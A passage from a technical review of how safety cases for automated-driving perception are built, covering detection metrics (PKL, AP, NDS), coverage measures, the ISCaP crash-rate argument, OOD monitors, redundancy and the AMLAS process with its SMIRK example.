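Suppose the network gives a 90% probability of stopping short of a pedestrian on the road and 10% of driving on, but these probabilities are reversed when she is missing from the detections. That time step contributes $0.9\ln 9+0.1\ln\frac19\approx1.76$. Missing a car in a nearby car park contributes nothing if the probabilities stay the same.

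To compare PKL with NDS, Philion and colleagues picked 75 scenes in which the two metrics ranked the danger of two sets of errors in opposite order. They asked online workers which set was more dangerous, and 79% of the 730 answers matched PKL's ranking. Some of the workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task. The survey also measured only agreement with lay intuition, not whether PKL predicts collisions.

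PKL also has the weaknesses of its planner. If the planner hardly reacts to pedestrians, a missed pedestrian hardly affects the score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore advises engineers to verify the planner before using it for scoring and to compare only scores from the same planner. A carmaker that updates its planner would have to rescore its old detectors.

In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use the planner while the car is driving to choose what to examine at higher resolution. Their software inserts an imaginary object at each of many positions and checks whether the planner's action would change. It then examines only the parts of the image where an object would matter, plus the detections on which the current action depends. Their comparisons also show that many perception errors make no difference to braking. On nuScenes, detectors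 given a small and a larger copy of the image led to the same choice (keep speed, slow or brake hard) in 92.7% of frames. On two other datasets, they did so in 85.3% and 78.8% of frames. Most frames require no braking, however, so agreement can be high despite errors in the few frames that matter.

### Detection scores and collisions in simulation

A closed-loop test lets the car act on its detections, which affects what happens next, while an open-loop test compares the detector's outputs with a recording. Schreier and colleagues measured how closely open-loop detection scores correlate with closed-loop driving results. They trained eight designs of LiDAR detector and saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training, producing 16 detectors of varying quality. With each detector, a simulated car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic in the CARLA simulator, with the rest of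 the driving software unchanged. The table gives the strength of the correlation between each open-loop score and two results: the number of collisions and CARLA's driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. A value of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Offline score | Collisions | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| AP weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 | below 0.805 |
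| NDS | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| AP | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Shift in the path's end point | 0.653 | 0.703 |

The study by Schreier and colleagues is close to the trial that would validate a detection metric, and its results are better for AP than AP's critics might have expected. Vehicles crashed less when their detectors had higher AP, and weighting AP by distance strengthened the relationship. Planner-based scores tracked crashes less closely than plain AP did. The researchers measured how far the planned path moved and did not test PKL, but they caution against relying on planner-based scores alone.

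These correlations would still give a safety case little support. With only 16 detectors, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.903 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.97, so the data can't show whether NDS or AP correlates more strongly with collisions. Including half-trained detectors widened the range of quality, so the correlation would probably be weaker among the good detectors that a carmaker chooses between. All 16 used the same planner, and the offline scores came from the same simulated drives in which the collisions happened. Most importantly, a correlation helps to rank detectors but doesn't convert an AP into a collision rate on real streets.

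Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with detectors since. More recent work compares open-loop and closed-loop scores for complete driving models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) covers eight models. Their distance from the recorded human path had no reliable relationship with their driving score in simulation (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). A composite score that includes safety and progress correlated much better with the driving score, at 0.90, but its collision component reached only 0.45 because the models' collision scores were already bunched near the maximum. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 training checkpoints of one driving model and found that open-loop collision scores correlated negatively with closed-loop performance. The paper suggests that the open-loop test misleads because its recorded traffic never reacts to the car. These results don't carry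 over directly to detectors, but they are a good reason not to trust a metric just because it is called a collision score.

Pham Cong and colleagues ran 155 braking routes in CARLA three times each. Preventable collisions occurred in 1.5%, 1.7% and 1.1% of drives with images 320, 512 and 960 pixels on the long side, and in 0.4% with planner-guided perception. That is about seven, eight, five and two collisions, too few to rank the methods. Unnecessary hard braking was common enough to measure, and fell from 3.97 occurrences per drive at 960 pixels to 3.07 with planner guidance.

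### Choosing test images by risk

Even a good metric gives a misleading result if the test images contain few dangerous situations. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes a procedure called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. A slice is a subset of the images that share a risky condition. Hüger asked a language model to suggest conditions and then cut the list to six that simple software could recognise: pedestrians near vehicles that may hide them, night, small or distant pedestrians, glare, crowds and blur. Each slice receives a weight

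$$w_i\propto\frac{\text{Severity}_i\times\text{Exposure}_i\times\text{Overreliance}_i}{\text{Detectability}_i}$$

and each image $x$ a score

$$r(x)=\sum_i w_i z_i(x)+\lambda u(x)$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is 1 if the image belongs to slice $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the optional term $\lambda u(x)$ can account for things like poor image quality. Hüger set the weights by judgement. An image with small pedestrians (0.15), a crowd (0.08) and a vehicle that may hide someone (0.23) scores 0.46. Testers examine the highest-scoring images and report how many came from each slice.

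Hüger applied this to a small pedestrian detector and 1,000 images from a public driving dataset. The measure of success was the share of selected images that belonged to a risk slice and contained at least one missed pedestrian. That share was 34.0% for 200 random images, 35.0% for 200 chosen by simple rules and 98.5% for the 200 with the highest risk scores.

Most of that improvement follows from the definition. Of the 1,000 images, 634 had a risk score of zero and therefore could not count, whatever the detector missed in them. A typical random sample of 200 would contain only about 73 images that could count, so it could score at most about 37%. In the actual random sample, 68 images counted. The detector also missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in that sample, so nearly any image with people in it would have exposed a failure. The experiment includes no driving outcomes. It shows that the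 procedure selects images from the slices, but it is weak evidence that the weights reflect danger.

The tags can also miss failures, because the software recognises small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles from the detector's own output. If the detector overlooks a lone pedestrian in clear daylight, the image scores zero and testers may never look at it. Hüger acknowledges that the tags and the detector may share failures, and suggests keeping random samples as a control.

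The reporting rule is the more useful part for a safety case. Only two of the 1,000 images showed night and three showed glare, so the rule requires the developers to state that they have almost no evidence about either condition.

### Coverage as evidence of adequate testing

Researchers have looked for an equivalent of structural coverage that works for neural networks, and neuron coverage is the best-known attempt. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and its activation is the number it produces for a given image. Testers choose a threshold and count the neurons whose activation exceeds it for at least one test image:

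$$\text{neuron coverage}=\frac{\#\{\text{neurons activated by at least one test image}\}}{\#\{\text{neurons}\}}$$

Tests reach full neuron coverage once they have activated every neuron at some point, even if the network's answers were wrong or the images didn't resemble the streets where the car will drive. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that raising neuron coverage produced test sets that found fewer defects and contained less natural images.

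Some safety engineers still use related measures. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) look for test data that makes a network fail, and one of their tools tracks which combinations of neurons the tests have activated. Their stop-sign classifier missed 3.33% of signs in the original test set and 98.33% in artificial images made to activate the remaining combinations. Unless such images can occur on a road, the higher miss rate is little evidence about the classifier's safety. Sahu and Carlan name several newer methods that could replace the neuron measure, but concede that trusting a metric and a threshold found by experiment is currently the only choice.

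Data coverage is easier to interpret, since it counts situations instead of neurons. For a network that marks railway tracks in images, Sahu and Carlan listed 714 possible pairs of labels, such as a weather condition and a type of track. The test set contained 712 of them, or more than 99%. But the weather labels covered only sun, rain and cloud, not fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the images, the network's mean IoU (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes) fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

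The coverage figure was correct for the listed labels, but the list was incomplete. A single image is also enough to cover a pair. Data coverage can therefore show that a known situation is missing from the tests, but a high value is no evidence that the component works in the situations covered.

### From a crash rate to a miss rate

All these approaches start from the detector and try to relate its performance more closely to harm. Engineers can also start from an acceptable crash rate and work out what the detector has to achieve. Safety cases often don't connect the crash rate to the detector's performance. The templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include a sample claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but no argument connecting the two. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) make this criticism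 in *The missing link* and propose the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) to provide that argument.

ISCaP begins with an upper limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash. Engineers divide this limit among hazardous misperception patterns, each of which pairs a driving scenario with a sequence of errors that would be dangerous in it. For each pattern they multiply three probabilities:

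$$P(\text{crash}\mid\text{scenario, errors})\times P(\text{errors}\mid\text{scenario})\times P(\text{scenario})$$

ISCaP then splits the middle term by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowding, and expresses it in terms of the miss rate on single frames. Where the safety contract assumes that a measured property matches the guarantee, ISCaP uses a calculation instead.

Salay and colleagues worked through one scenario, a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h with a LiDAR detector that processes 10 frames a second. From physics and simulation they found that an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, could cause a crash. The tracker keeps a vehicle in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so at least 14 misses are necessary. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If $p$ is the miss rate per frame and misses are independent,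 the probability of 14 or more is

$$\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}p^l(1-p)^{55-l}$$

They estimated $p$ from a public dataset and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval.

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper bound on $p$ | Probability of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

Weighting by how often each kind of scene occurs gives a probability of about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Salay and colleagues assumed that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every intersection, 500 metres apart, and that every such error pattern ends in a crash. The result is at most $2.2\times10^{-7}$ crashes per frame, which corresponds to one crash every 5,000 kilometres from this hazard alone. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, but a carmaker would still have to lower it a great deal.

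Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the calculated total, although the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower there than in ordinary scenes. The bound for crowded scenes is high because there were only 67 frames, of which the detector missed three. Collecting more crowded scenes might reduce the bound considerably without any change to the detector. If the developers retrain the detector, they only have to replace the miss rates at the bottom of the argument and recalculate.

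The weakest premise is independence, which was also a problem in Pai's airport example. Salay and colleagues concede that it fails for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose one stopped vehicle in 1,000 has a shape that the detector never recognises. The average miss rate per frame would hardly change, but the probability of a dangerous sequence would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated bound, and the pessimistic estimate would become one crash every 500 kilometres.

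The argument is also incomplete because Salay and colleagues leave the risk from all unlisted scenarios as an unknown term. They suggest basing the list on a US classification of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and using the remaining 0.6% to estimate what the list leaves out. But those crashes involved human drivers, and a perception system might cause crashes that people rarely do, such as driving into a stopped lorry because its colour resembles the sky.

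Even so, ISCaP requires the right measurement. A limit of fewer than 14 misses in 55 frames separates the two pedestrian detectors that recall could not distinguish. Detector A would miss about three frames in any such approach, and detector B could miss as many as 50. Developers can avoid the independence assumption by counting dangerous sequences in recorded approaches. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, they would need about 30,000 independent approaches with no dangerous sequence, including enough of the unusual vehicles and pedestrians that the detector is most likely to lose.

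## Mitigations whose benefit has not been established

When a safety case relies on a mitigation, Burton and Herd want evidence of the types and proportion of remaining errors it can handle. Four common mitigations are out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, uncertainty estimation, robustness training and redundancy. Developers usually know how each works but not what proportion of errors it handles on the road.

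### Out-of-distribution detection

An OOD detector is a monitor that scores how unfamiliar each image, or each detected object, is to the network. One common method stores the network's internal values for the training images, called features, and measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest stored ones. Other methods use the network's output scores. Developers choose a threshold, often one that lets 95% of familiar examples pass, and the monitor raises an alarm for anything beyond it. The car can then slow down, rely more on its radar or ask the driver to take over. SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency brake, has a monitor of this kind.

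The safety claim is that the monitor catches the inputs on which the detector is likely to fail. Burton and Herd divide this claim into three assertions, which safety-case authors can mark in a GSN diagram as assurance claim points. The context assertion is that unfamiliar inputs occur in operation and cause failures. The evidence assertion is that tests show the monitor works on the inputs the car will encounter. The inference assertion is that catching such inputs is relevant to reducing failures.

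### Do unfamiliar inputs cause misses?

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues work through an example of a stop-sign detector for German streets. The probability that it misses a sign without giving a warning must stay below 0.002. They suppose that 1 image in 2,000 comes from outside the intended scope, because cars cross into France and sign designs change. Nobody can test everything outside the scope, so they assume that the detector fails there every time. If $q$ is the probability of a miss within the scope and $u$ the share of images from outside it, then

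$$P(\text{miss})\le q(1-u)+u$$

With $u=0.0005$, the developers have to show that $q$ is below about 0.0015 instead of 0.002. If $u$ were 0.002, images from outside the scope would account for the whole target, and no test result could show that the component meets it.

A monitor that caught a share $d$ of these images would reduce the last term to $u(1-d)$. To claim this reduction, developers need to know both $u$ and $d$, and Kläs and colleagues expect $u$ to depend partly on expert judgement. An out-of-scope image can also look familiar. A French stop sign looks much like a German one, so the monitor would probably let it pass, and the detector would probably recognise it.

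Unfamiliar conditions do not always make a detector worse. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on everyday photographs and on several collections of unusual images. YOLOv8 detected 64.3% of the people in the everyday photographs and 66.1% in images with rain, snow or fog, but only 24.9% in sketches and 9.5% in tattoos. The collections show different people at different sizes, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the kinds of images with the lowest detection rates are the least likely to appear in front of a car.

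### Do the tests resemble the road?

Researchers usually test OOD methods for driving on public datasets of road images that contain strange objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses five of these datasets. Three focus on objects such as animals and unusual vehicles, and two on small obstacles such as boxes and debris. The woman with the umbrella and the low sun behind her is an ordinary pedestrian in difficult light, so she fits neither group.

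The collections are also small. *ClimaOoD* (2025) notes that one of the few with varied weather has only 468 images. Some labels are questionable too. According to *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025), one benchmark counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in the standard training set. A monitor that correctly classifies a child as familiar would score lower on that benchmark.

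A method that scores well on these benchmarks may still cause false alarms in a car. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports that RPL, a method from 2023, wrongly flags 2.52% of normal pixels on road images from the Fishyscapes benchmark, compared with 10.36% for an older method that uses only the network's output scores. But *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that the usual scoring hides detections that would cause false alarms when a car processes the full image. If RPL's rate held across a full image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, it would wrongly flag about 53,000 pixels. Whether the car would brake for them depends on where they are and how they cluster, which the percentage does not measure.

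Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found a more serious problem with tests of object detectors. They ran detectors trained on BDD100K's driving images on photographs of objects that the detectors had never learned. In one set, a detector drew no box in 59% of the photographs. The OOD methods score only the boxes a detector draws, so the established benchmark ignored those photographs and did not penalise the methods for missing the objects in them.

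Montoya and colleagues then counted how many of the labelled unknown objects each type of method found. Those using output scores found about 3%, and those using internal features found about 9%. The usual benchmark scores had barely reflected these low rates. The percentages may not apply to a car, because the photographs came from general collections rather than roads, and a lower confidence threshold would have given the methods more boxes to score. Even in a car, though, a monitor that scores boxes cannot warn about a pedestrian who has no box.

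### Does catching unfamiliar inputs prevent misses?

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of OOD inputs, but only 30% of the detector's misses come from such inputs. Of 1,000 misses, 300 are on OOD inputs, and the monitor flags 270 of these if it does as well on them as on other OOD inputs. Misses fall by at most

$$0.90\times0.30=27\%$$

apart from a few others that false alarms happen to cover. If the car can respond in time to only 80% of the alarms, the reduction is 21.6%. Even a perfect monitor could not exceed 30%, because 700 of the misses occur on images that resemble the training data.

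Zimmermann and colleagues used each monitor as a gate that rejects suspicious images, then calculated recall on the images it accepted. They set every threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Without a gate, YOLOv8's recall on everyday photographs was 64.3%. Three established out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods raised it to between 65.1% and 65.5%, a relative reduction in the miss rate of only 2% to 3%. They explain that a detector can fail on familiar kinds of images for reasons unrelated to novelty.

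The paper's own monitor, KGFP, was trained on labelled failures to predict whether YOLOv8 had missed a person. It compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and treats disagreement as a warning. KGFP raised recall among accepted images to 84.5%. Because the out-of-distribution (OOD) methods were not trained on labelled failures, the fairer comparison is with a simpler monitor trained on the same labels as KGFP, which reached 69.1%.

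The 84.5% figure leaves out the people in the rejected images. Even if the detector had missed everyone in those images, the accepted images could have contained at most 64.3/84.5, or 76%, of all the people. The gate therefore rejected images containing at least 24% of the people, and a car would need some other way to avoid those people.

The benefit also shrank when conditions changed. In images with rain, snow or fog, KGFP raised recall from 66.1% to 71.4%, while the simpler monitor lowered it to 65.2%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, KGFP's reported recall averaged 34.2%, compared with 29.1% without a gate, although the paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar kinds too. None of these images came from a driving dataset, so the size of the benefit for a car is unknown.

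Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that popular out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods detect whether an input has unusual features or makes the network uncertain, which is different from whether it is OOD. They found that larger models, more training data and training on outliers did not remove the resulting errors. Developers who want to prevent missed pedestrians would probably do better to predict misses directly, as KGFP does.

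### The cost of false alarms

At 10 images a second, a car processes 36,000 images in an hour. Suppose 36 of these are OOD, and the monitor flags 90% of them and 1% of the others. It raises about 32 correct alarms and 360 false ones, so about 92% of its alarms are false. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows how false alarms could arise on a real road, since two earlier methods labelled tree trunks in forests as OOD. A car that braked for every alarm would be a hazard on a wooded road.

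Developers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but waiting for five images takes half a second, in which a car at 14 m/s travels 7 metres. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) face the same trade-off in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how BMW assured its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, for use in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one worked example, filtering out rapid changes in the sensor readings causes most of the delay before braking. They keep the filter because the risk of false braking would be too high without it.

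Needless braking can cancel a monitor's benefit. Suppose a monitor prevents one collision with a pedestrian per million kilometres but causes one needless emergency stop per 1,000 kilometres. If one stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor causes as many collisions as it prevents. The collisions it causes may be less severe, but a safety case that counts only the prevented ones overstates the benefit.

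### Uncertainty estimation

Developers can also make the detector report its uncertainty, for example by training several networks separately and comparing their outputs. If five networks give the same object scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.62, and the wide spread warns that the detection may be wrong. The safety claim is that the car can act cautiously when the detector is likely to be wrong. In the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues, a missed sign violates the safety target only if the component gives no warning, so good uncertainty estimates would directly help to meet the target.

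Evidence that mitigations work is weakest for missed objects, the failure that matters most. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for LiDAR detectors, notes that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, and that a missed object may produce no detection and therefore no confidence score to check. Better calibration does not help with missed objects. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.9, and 900 of them are correct. It is perfectly calibrated at that score, even if it draws no box for another 100 pedestrians.

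High uncertainty can also have a harmless cause. A distant upright shape may be a person or a postbox, and a good network should be unsure which, even if it was trained on thousands of both. Li and colleagues therefore object to treating high uncertainty as a sign that an input is OOD. It would be more useful to establish whether uncertainty rises early enough before a dangerous miss for the car to act on it.

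*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies ISCaP, the safety case template of Salay and colleagues, to a perception monitor. It counts a missed car as hazardous only if the car is in a region of interest. In an example with a stopped car, five more misses after the tracker loses the car lead to a crash, so a warning that comes only when the tracker loses the car leaves at most half a second to react. Developers should therefore report how often the warning comes in time, which an average calibration score does not measure.

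### Robustness training

Robustness training exposes the network to altered images so that similar changes will not mislead it later. The simplest version adds artificial fog, blur or noise to the training images and keeps the original labels. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging small change to each image:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(M_w(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

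Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label and $w$ the network's weights. The change $\delta$ may alter each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, and $L$ measures how wrong the network's output is. The inner part finds the allowed change that causes the largest error, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that error on average.

The safety claim is that the detector will keep working when rain, dirt or sensor noise alters the image. Testing with the same kinds of artificial change used in training shows only that the training achieved its aim. Low sun alters large parts of an image at once, so a network can resist every change smaller than $\varepsilon$ and still fail to detect the woman with the umbrella. Artificial fog is closer to a real condition, but developers have to show that the gains carry over to real fog. Sahu and Carlan exposed a weakness in their network by adding fog to railway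 images. This method is useful for finding problems, but the result doesn't show that training on such images would fix them.

Robustness training can also make the detector worse in ordinary conditions. Suppose 1% of the pedestrians a car meets are in fog. Training on foggy images raises recall in fog from 60% to 80% but lowers it elsewhere from 99.3% to 98.9%. The overall miss rate changes from

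$$0.01\times0.40+0.99\times0.007\approx1.09\%$$

to

$$0.01\times0.20+0.99\times0.011\approx1.29\%$$

The detector misses half as many people in fog but about 18% more overall. That could still be worthwhile if misses in fog are much more dangerous, for example because the driver can't see the pedestrian either. Burton and Herd want developers who update a model in service to show that improving one property has not made another unacceptably worse. The same check would be a sensible minimum for robustness training before release.

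### Redundancy and plausibility checks

Redundancy means having more than one way to detect the pedestrian. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 in 1,000 pedestrians and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. If instead 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that defeats both, the probability is

$$0.05\times0.001+(0.95\times0.001)^2\approx0.000051$$

or about 1 in 20,000. This small overlap makes the combined system 50 times worse than the calculation with independent failures suggests. Improving the radar's individual failures would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared ones.

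The number of sensors is a poor guide to safety because different types of sensors provide different parts of the necessary information. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers. For example, a radar may detect a person in darkness but not read a traffic light, so it backs up the camera only for detecting people.

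Plausibility checks compare the detector's output with general knowledge, such as how far a person can move between two images. They can catch a pedestrian who vanishes in the middle of the road, as happened with detector B in the earlier example, but not a person the detector never found, because an empty road is plausible. A developer who reports how many errors such a check catches should therefore report separately how many of them were people missed from the start.

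### BMW's two-out-of-three vote

Werling and colleagues illustrate how redundancy can reduce the amount of testing. A car has a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To allow for the limited data, Werling and colleagues add 1 to the number of misses and 2 to the number of encounters, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss is

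$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3\approx1.1\times10^{-5}$$

Testing only the combined system would require about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Werling and colleagues conclude that the design reduces the required data by a factor of 100.

That saving depends on the independence assumption, which 1,000 encounters cannot test adequately. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 10,000 is in a place where two of the sensors both fail. The vote would then fail about ten times as often as calculated, but the 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such pedestrian. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters, the developers would need about 300,000 encounters without a joint failure, which is more data than the redundant design was supposed to save.

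Werling and colleagues make the assumption only for a first analysis. They point out that radar and LiDAR can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background, and that rain can shorten detection distances while making the road slippery. They therefore estimate performance separately for each scenario and train the channels on separate data. They also model common causes in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with probabilities attached.

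In one worked example, another vehicle partly blocks the lane. Even with the vote, the simulated injury rate is about 1.1 per million hours, roughly ten times the total risk budget, so Werling and colleagues limit the car's speed relative to traffic in the next lane. The numbers are illustrative, but this approach is a much better use of redundancy than multiplying three failure rates. It still depends on identifying the common causes, and Werling and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures make it hard to estimate how dependent the channels are on one another.

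*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses testing redundant channels separately and describes statistical models with and without dependence between sensor errors. It too warns that developers may find it hard to combine separate tests into an overall level of confidence.

### Programs that failed together

The classic test of independence, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, used ordinary software. Students at two American universities wrote programs to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers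 with those of a program that others had already tested extensively.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently, about 126 such tests would have been expected from their individual failure rates. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

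Some students had made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. Similarly, neural networks trained by different teams may all go wrong when a pedestrian appears in low sun.

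Redundancy can still reduce failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the experiment's data that a vote among three programs would fail about 19 times less often, on average, than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600 times. In data from another experiment, the improvement from voting ranged from about 2 to 64 times, depending on simulated sensor failures. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers can't easily predict how much a particular system will gain.

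Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not apply to other programs, and some evidence is more encouraging. In a separate study of 20 programs, *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults, fewer than 12% of which showed any positive correlation. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would easily have found them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Similarly, two pedestrian detectors trained on the same labelled images may inherit the same omissions. Separate training data should help, unless the teams collecting it all overlook the same cases, such as wheelchair users.

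### Studies that could validate a mitigation

An ablation study compares a system with and without one of its parts. For the OOD monitor, developers would run the same car with the monitor on and off and count dangerous misses, needless stops and collisions. Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of recall with and without a gate is an ablation, but it used photographs and did not include a car's response. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 27% reduction in dangerous misses on the road, developers would need to drive far enough for about 190 dangerous misses without the monitor, and then the same distance with it. At one dangerous miss per 10,000 kilometres, that is 1.9 million kilometres for each version. Replaying recorded or simulated scenes with both versions would take much less driving, but the scenes have to represent the ODD.

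Testing one mitigation at a time can also be misleading. If a monitor and a radar catch the same misses, removing either one changes little, so both might seem useless. Developers should test all four combinations: neither, each alone, and both. Werling and colleagues demonstrate the advantage of testing combinations with artificial data on how far away a sensor detects another vehicle. In 100 trials that changed one factor at a time, the vehicle's angle seemed not to matter, because it had no effect at the low speed used in those trials. In 96 trials that covered every combination, they found that the angle mattered at higher speeds.

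Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to check whether the mitigation responds. For example, developers could delete a pedestrian from the camera's output for 14 images and see whether the radar still makes the car brake. This can provide thousands of examples of a failure that would take years to collect on the road. Developers can use the results to estimate how often the mitigation works once that failure has occurred, but not how often the failure occurs. To test redundancy, they also have to inject causes that could affect both channels, such as bad weather, a stationary target or an error in a shared map. Disabling only the camera assumes that the channels fail independently, which the test is meant to check.

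In shadow operation, the mitigation runs on a car in real traffic without controlling the car. Developers record when it would have raised an alarm and compare this with what was actually there. Unlike field monitoring after a release, developers can do this before anyone depends on the mitigation. It is the most direct way to learn how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how many false alarms developers would have to accept. It can't fully show what would have happened if the car had braked, because other drivers would have reacted.

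Reviewers also have to examine images that the monitor did not flag. Suppose a monitor flags 100,000 of 10 million independent images, and reviewers find 270 missed pedestrians among those it flagged. They then check 10,000 randomly chosen images from the other 9.9 million and find one more. Scaled up, that is an estimated 990 misses in the unflagged images, so the monitor caught about 21% of the total. Because this estimate rests on a single miss, the 95% interval for the share caught runs from about 5% to 92%, and only labelling many more of the unflagged images would narrow it.

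## Building a safety argument for a learned component

Few developers will have run such studies for every metric and mitigation they rely on, but they still have to build a safety argument from the evidence they have. Researchers have proposed two main ways to organise this argument. AMLAS, from the University of York, follows the stages of developing a learned component. The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns starts from a list of known weaknesses of machine learning and requires evidence that each is absent.

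### AMLAS and its six stages

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) has six stages that run alongside development (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025). At each stage, the developers produce artefacts (documents, data and test results) and use them to fill in a GSN diagram template with the details of their own system. The completed diagrams together form the component's safety case.

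| Stage | Main artefacts | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component; the component's safety requirements | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable ML requirements; results of reviewing or simulating them | The ML requirements preserve the intent of the safety requirements |
| 3. Data | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal testing and verification | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
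| 4. Learning | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The model passes the internal tests, and the developers made appropriate choices |
| 5. Verification | Results on the verification data; any mathematical proofs | The model meets the ML requirements on data that its developers never used |
| 6. Deployment | A log of deployment assumptions; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the finished system |

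Developers return to earlier stages when they find a problem. If verification reveals failures in fog, for example, they may have to tighten the robustness requirements and collect more images.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a stop-sign detector. It must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. In stage 2, the developers translate these three requirements into a single ML requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

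A component can meet the translated ML requirement without meeting all the original requirements. Suppose a detector finds 92% of signs without any false detections but never finds the other 8%, however low the confidence threshold. Its average precision is 0.92, so it meets the ML requirement but misses the 95% target. Paterson and colleagues want developers to show that meeting the chosen average precision value is enough to meet all three original requirements. The stage 2 diagram has a place for this justification, but developers have to find the evidence.

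Stage 6 covers problems that appear only outside the laboratory. A car's computer may store the network's weights with fewer digits, which can worsen detection, so the developers repeat the verification tests on that computer. Clinical use can also expose hazards nobody listed at the start. In one AMLAS project on prostate cancer diagnosis, the team had to reconsider its hazard analysis because the software could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue.

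### SMIRK's requirements and data

The pedestrian emergency brake SMIRK has a complete AMLAS safety case with 34 artefacts. Borg and colleagues believe it is the first by anyone other than the method's inventors. They published the software, the data and the argument, so outsiders can check the case in unusual detail. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

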